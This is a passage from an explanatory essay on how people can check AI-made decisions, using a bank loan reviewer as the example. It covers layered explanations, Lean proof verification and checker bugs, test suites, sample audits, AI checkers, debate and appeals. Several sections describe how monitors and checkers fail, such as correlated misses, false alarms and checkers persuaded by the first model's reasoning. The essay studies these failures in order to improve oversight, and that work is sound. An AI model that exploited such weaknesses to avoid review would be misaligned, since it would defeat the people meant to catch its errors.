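For some data, nobody has a readable model that works well enough. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models with one curve per input lose accuracy when results depend mostly on combinations of many inputs. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is likely to be larger for data with very many inputs or subtle patterns. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

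Letters and bank statements are also a poor fit for a points table. The bank could have a language model extract ten facts from them and score those facts with a short table. The reviewer could read the scoring but would have to check the extraction, where the model could easily mix up two customers.

### Putting the details one click away

A layered explanation starts with a summary and lets the reader open the details behind any part of it. The bank could sort its 301 inputs into 17 groups of about 18 and describe each group in 20 words. The reviewer could read all the summaries and every entry in one group in just under three minutes, while reading everything would take 25 minutes. But if one entry is wrong and she picks a group at random, she has about a 6% chance of opening the group that contains it.

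Chen and colleagues' map of a reasoning trace has such layers, with summaries of each section between the overview and the original text. One participant, a mathematics student, used it on a 97-step trace. She started at the final answer and followed the red links, which mark suspected errors, back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. Participants rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, although one complained that the links became impossible to follow once many crossed.

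The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and each spent part of a 50-minute session on just two cases. The study therefore doesn't show whether a busy reviewer would open the details unprompted, and approval fatigue is a reason to doubt it. The red marks also showed participants where to look. A summary like "payment history raises the risk" doesn't do that for the bank's reviewer. It would help her more if it began with whatever doesn't fit, such as the mismatched address, even if the model gave that no weight.

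### Checking the result

Reviewers don't have to read how an AI reached an answer if they can reliably check the answer itself. The verifiability hypothesis favours explanations that people can check for the same reason. Mathematics is the best example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

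The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, is 17 million lines long. If each line took as long to read as ten words of English, a person would need 16 months without sleep to read it all. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked it in less than 28 minutes.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

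People still have to read the statement, because a computer can't tell whether it matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but a different mistake could make a statement true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

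Even the statement of a theorem can be long. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's standard library, but that of a recent theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A reader also has to check that the code and the paper are about the same result. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

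A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written explanation beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. Similarly, a correct answer can come with an invalid reasoning trace.

The checker can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it, although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the two programs accepted the disproof because of different bugs. He concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date.

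Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is more sceptical of independent checkers. It says its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main checker had accepted, and it compares using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

Lean's developers responded by adding a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledges that the software used to build and run this checker could still contain bugs. A second version in another programming language reduces that risk. People still have to trust that set theory is consistent, which the proof assumes, and that Lean's original checker verified the proof correctly.

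Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines, far too many for a person to review closely. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. The new version passed them all, and nobody had skipped or deleted any.

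It still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an instruction worked in the debugging version but disappeared from the version for users. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so they are weaker evidence than a proof, which covers every case.

Reviewers can't check most loan decisions with a proof or a test. A proof needs an exact statement of what is correct, and nobody can write one for "this applicant should get the loan". A test needs a right answer to compare with, which the bank never gets for an applicant it declined. Doctors have a similar problem, because the outcome of one treatment doesn't show how the same patient would have done on another.

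A computer could prove that the bank's model gives this application 112 points, but the proof would be valid even though one of the inputs belongs to another customer. Software can still test some parts of the decision, such as whether the personal details on each account match the application.

### Auditing a sample

The bank can also check a few decisions thoroughly instead of checking all of them badly. Suppose auditors choose 300 decisions at random, examine every entry, and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean sample is

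(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of decisions closely approximates the limit.

At five hours per application, the audit would take one person about 215 working days. That is a lot of work for a small lender but little for a large one, because the same sample is enough whether the lender makes 10,000 decisions or ten million. However, a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year could pass this audit and still get almost 1,000 of them wrong.

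The sample is likely to miss rare errors. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the sample has a 74% chance of not including it. The auditors would need about 3,000 error-free decisions to lower the limit to 0.1%.

A low average error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. If 0.5% of applicants share a name with another customer, and half of those applicants' files contain the other person's debts, the error rate is 50% for this group but only 0.25% overall. In that case, 47% of random audits of 300 applicants would find none of these errors. Sampling 300 people from this group would expose the problem, but the bank would first have to suspect that shared names were causing errors.

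The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every error they see. If they notice only half, the limit rises from 1% to 2%. If they notice 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it rises to about 7%. The bank can estimate the share its auditors notice by planting errors in some of the files. But even excellent auditors can identify only wrong entries and broken rules. They can't tell which applicants would have repaid. A clean result is also weak evidence about the next version of the model.

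### Having another AI read the file

Software can read every page of every file and flag the doubtful parts for the reviewer. To test their tool, Chen and colleagues had people label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 reasoning traces. The tool caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a trace with 100 steps and ten errors would get about 26 flags, eight of them correct. The reviewer would have about 26 steps to check instead of 100, but she would miss two errors if she checked only those.

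When GPT-5 was also asked to find the errors directly, it caught 66% of them with one prompt and 4% with another. A bank therefore can't assume that a capable model will be a good checker, and has to test the exact prompt it plans to use.

False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. If one loan file in 1,000 contains another customer's missed payment, and a checker catches 80% of those files but wrongly flags 2% of the others, only about one flag in 26 will be right. The reviewer might start ignoring the flags, as people do with other alarms. If each flag quoted its evidence, she could dismiss false alarms quickly, but she would still have to trust the checker about anything it didn't flag.

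A checker that reads the first model's reasoning may also be persuaded by it. Sumner tried to avoid this by giving each code change to at least two separate copies of Claude, which saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. They found serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, although both they and the tests missed the 19 known faults. For a loan, the second AI could receive the applicant's file without the first AI's statement that the applicant had missed a payment.

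Another proposal is debate, in which one AI argues for the refusal, another argues against it, and the reviewer decides who is right. The AI arguing for the applicant would look for weaknesses in the case for refusal, such as a wrongly recorded payment. But if neither AI notices the mismatched address, the reviewer will only hear them argue about how much a missed payment should count.

Adding checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 20% if they missed exactly the same ones. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, and the Collatz case shows that even separately written programs can fail on the same input. The bank can measure this overlap without understanding how the checkers work, by planting known errors in old files and counting how many the checkers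 find, separately and together. This test reveals little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Asking the person affected

The applicant is better placed than any reviewer to notice that a missed payment belongs to another customer. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it, and that general information about the system is not enough.

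Before a bank refuses an applicant, it could show her the three inputs that could each reverse the decision alone and ask her to confirm them. Applicants have an incentive to lie, so the bank would need evidence, but only for the entries she disputed. The method works less well if no single input can reverse the decision, or if very many can.

A reviewer can also supply facts the model never had, such as a new job. Rudin points out that when a model is unreadable, it is very hard to judge how much such a fact should change the result. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and some may not know it is missing. With a points table, the reviewer could at least see whether a fact had already been counted.

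A legal right to contest a decision helps only people who use it. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected, 95% of wrong refusals would remain. Applicants who get a loan they can't afford are unlikely to complain until it is too late.

A few appeals can still expose a widespread fault. If a bank refuses 100 applicants because of other people's debts, and each independently has a 5% chance of appealing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. The bank then has to look for other files in which the names match but the dates of birth don't. If it corrects only the record of the person who appealed, the other applicants will still be without a loan.
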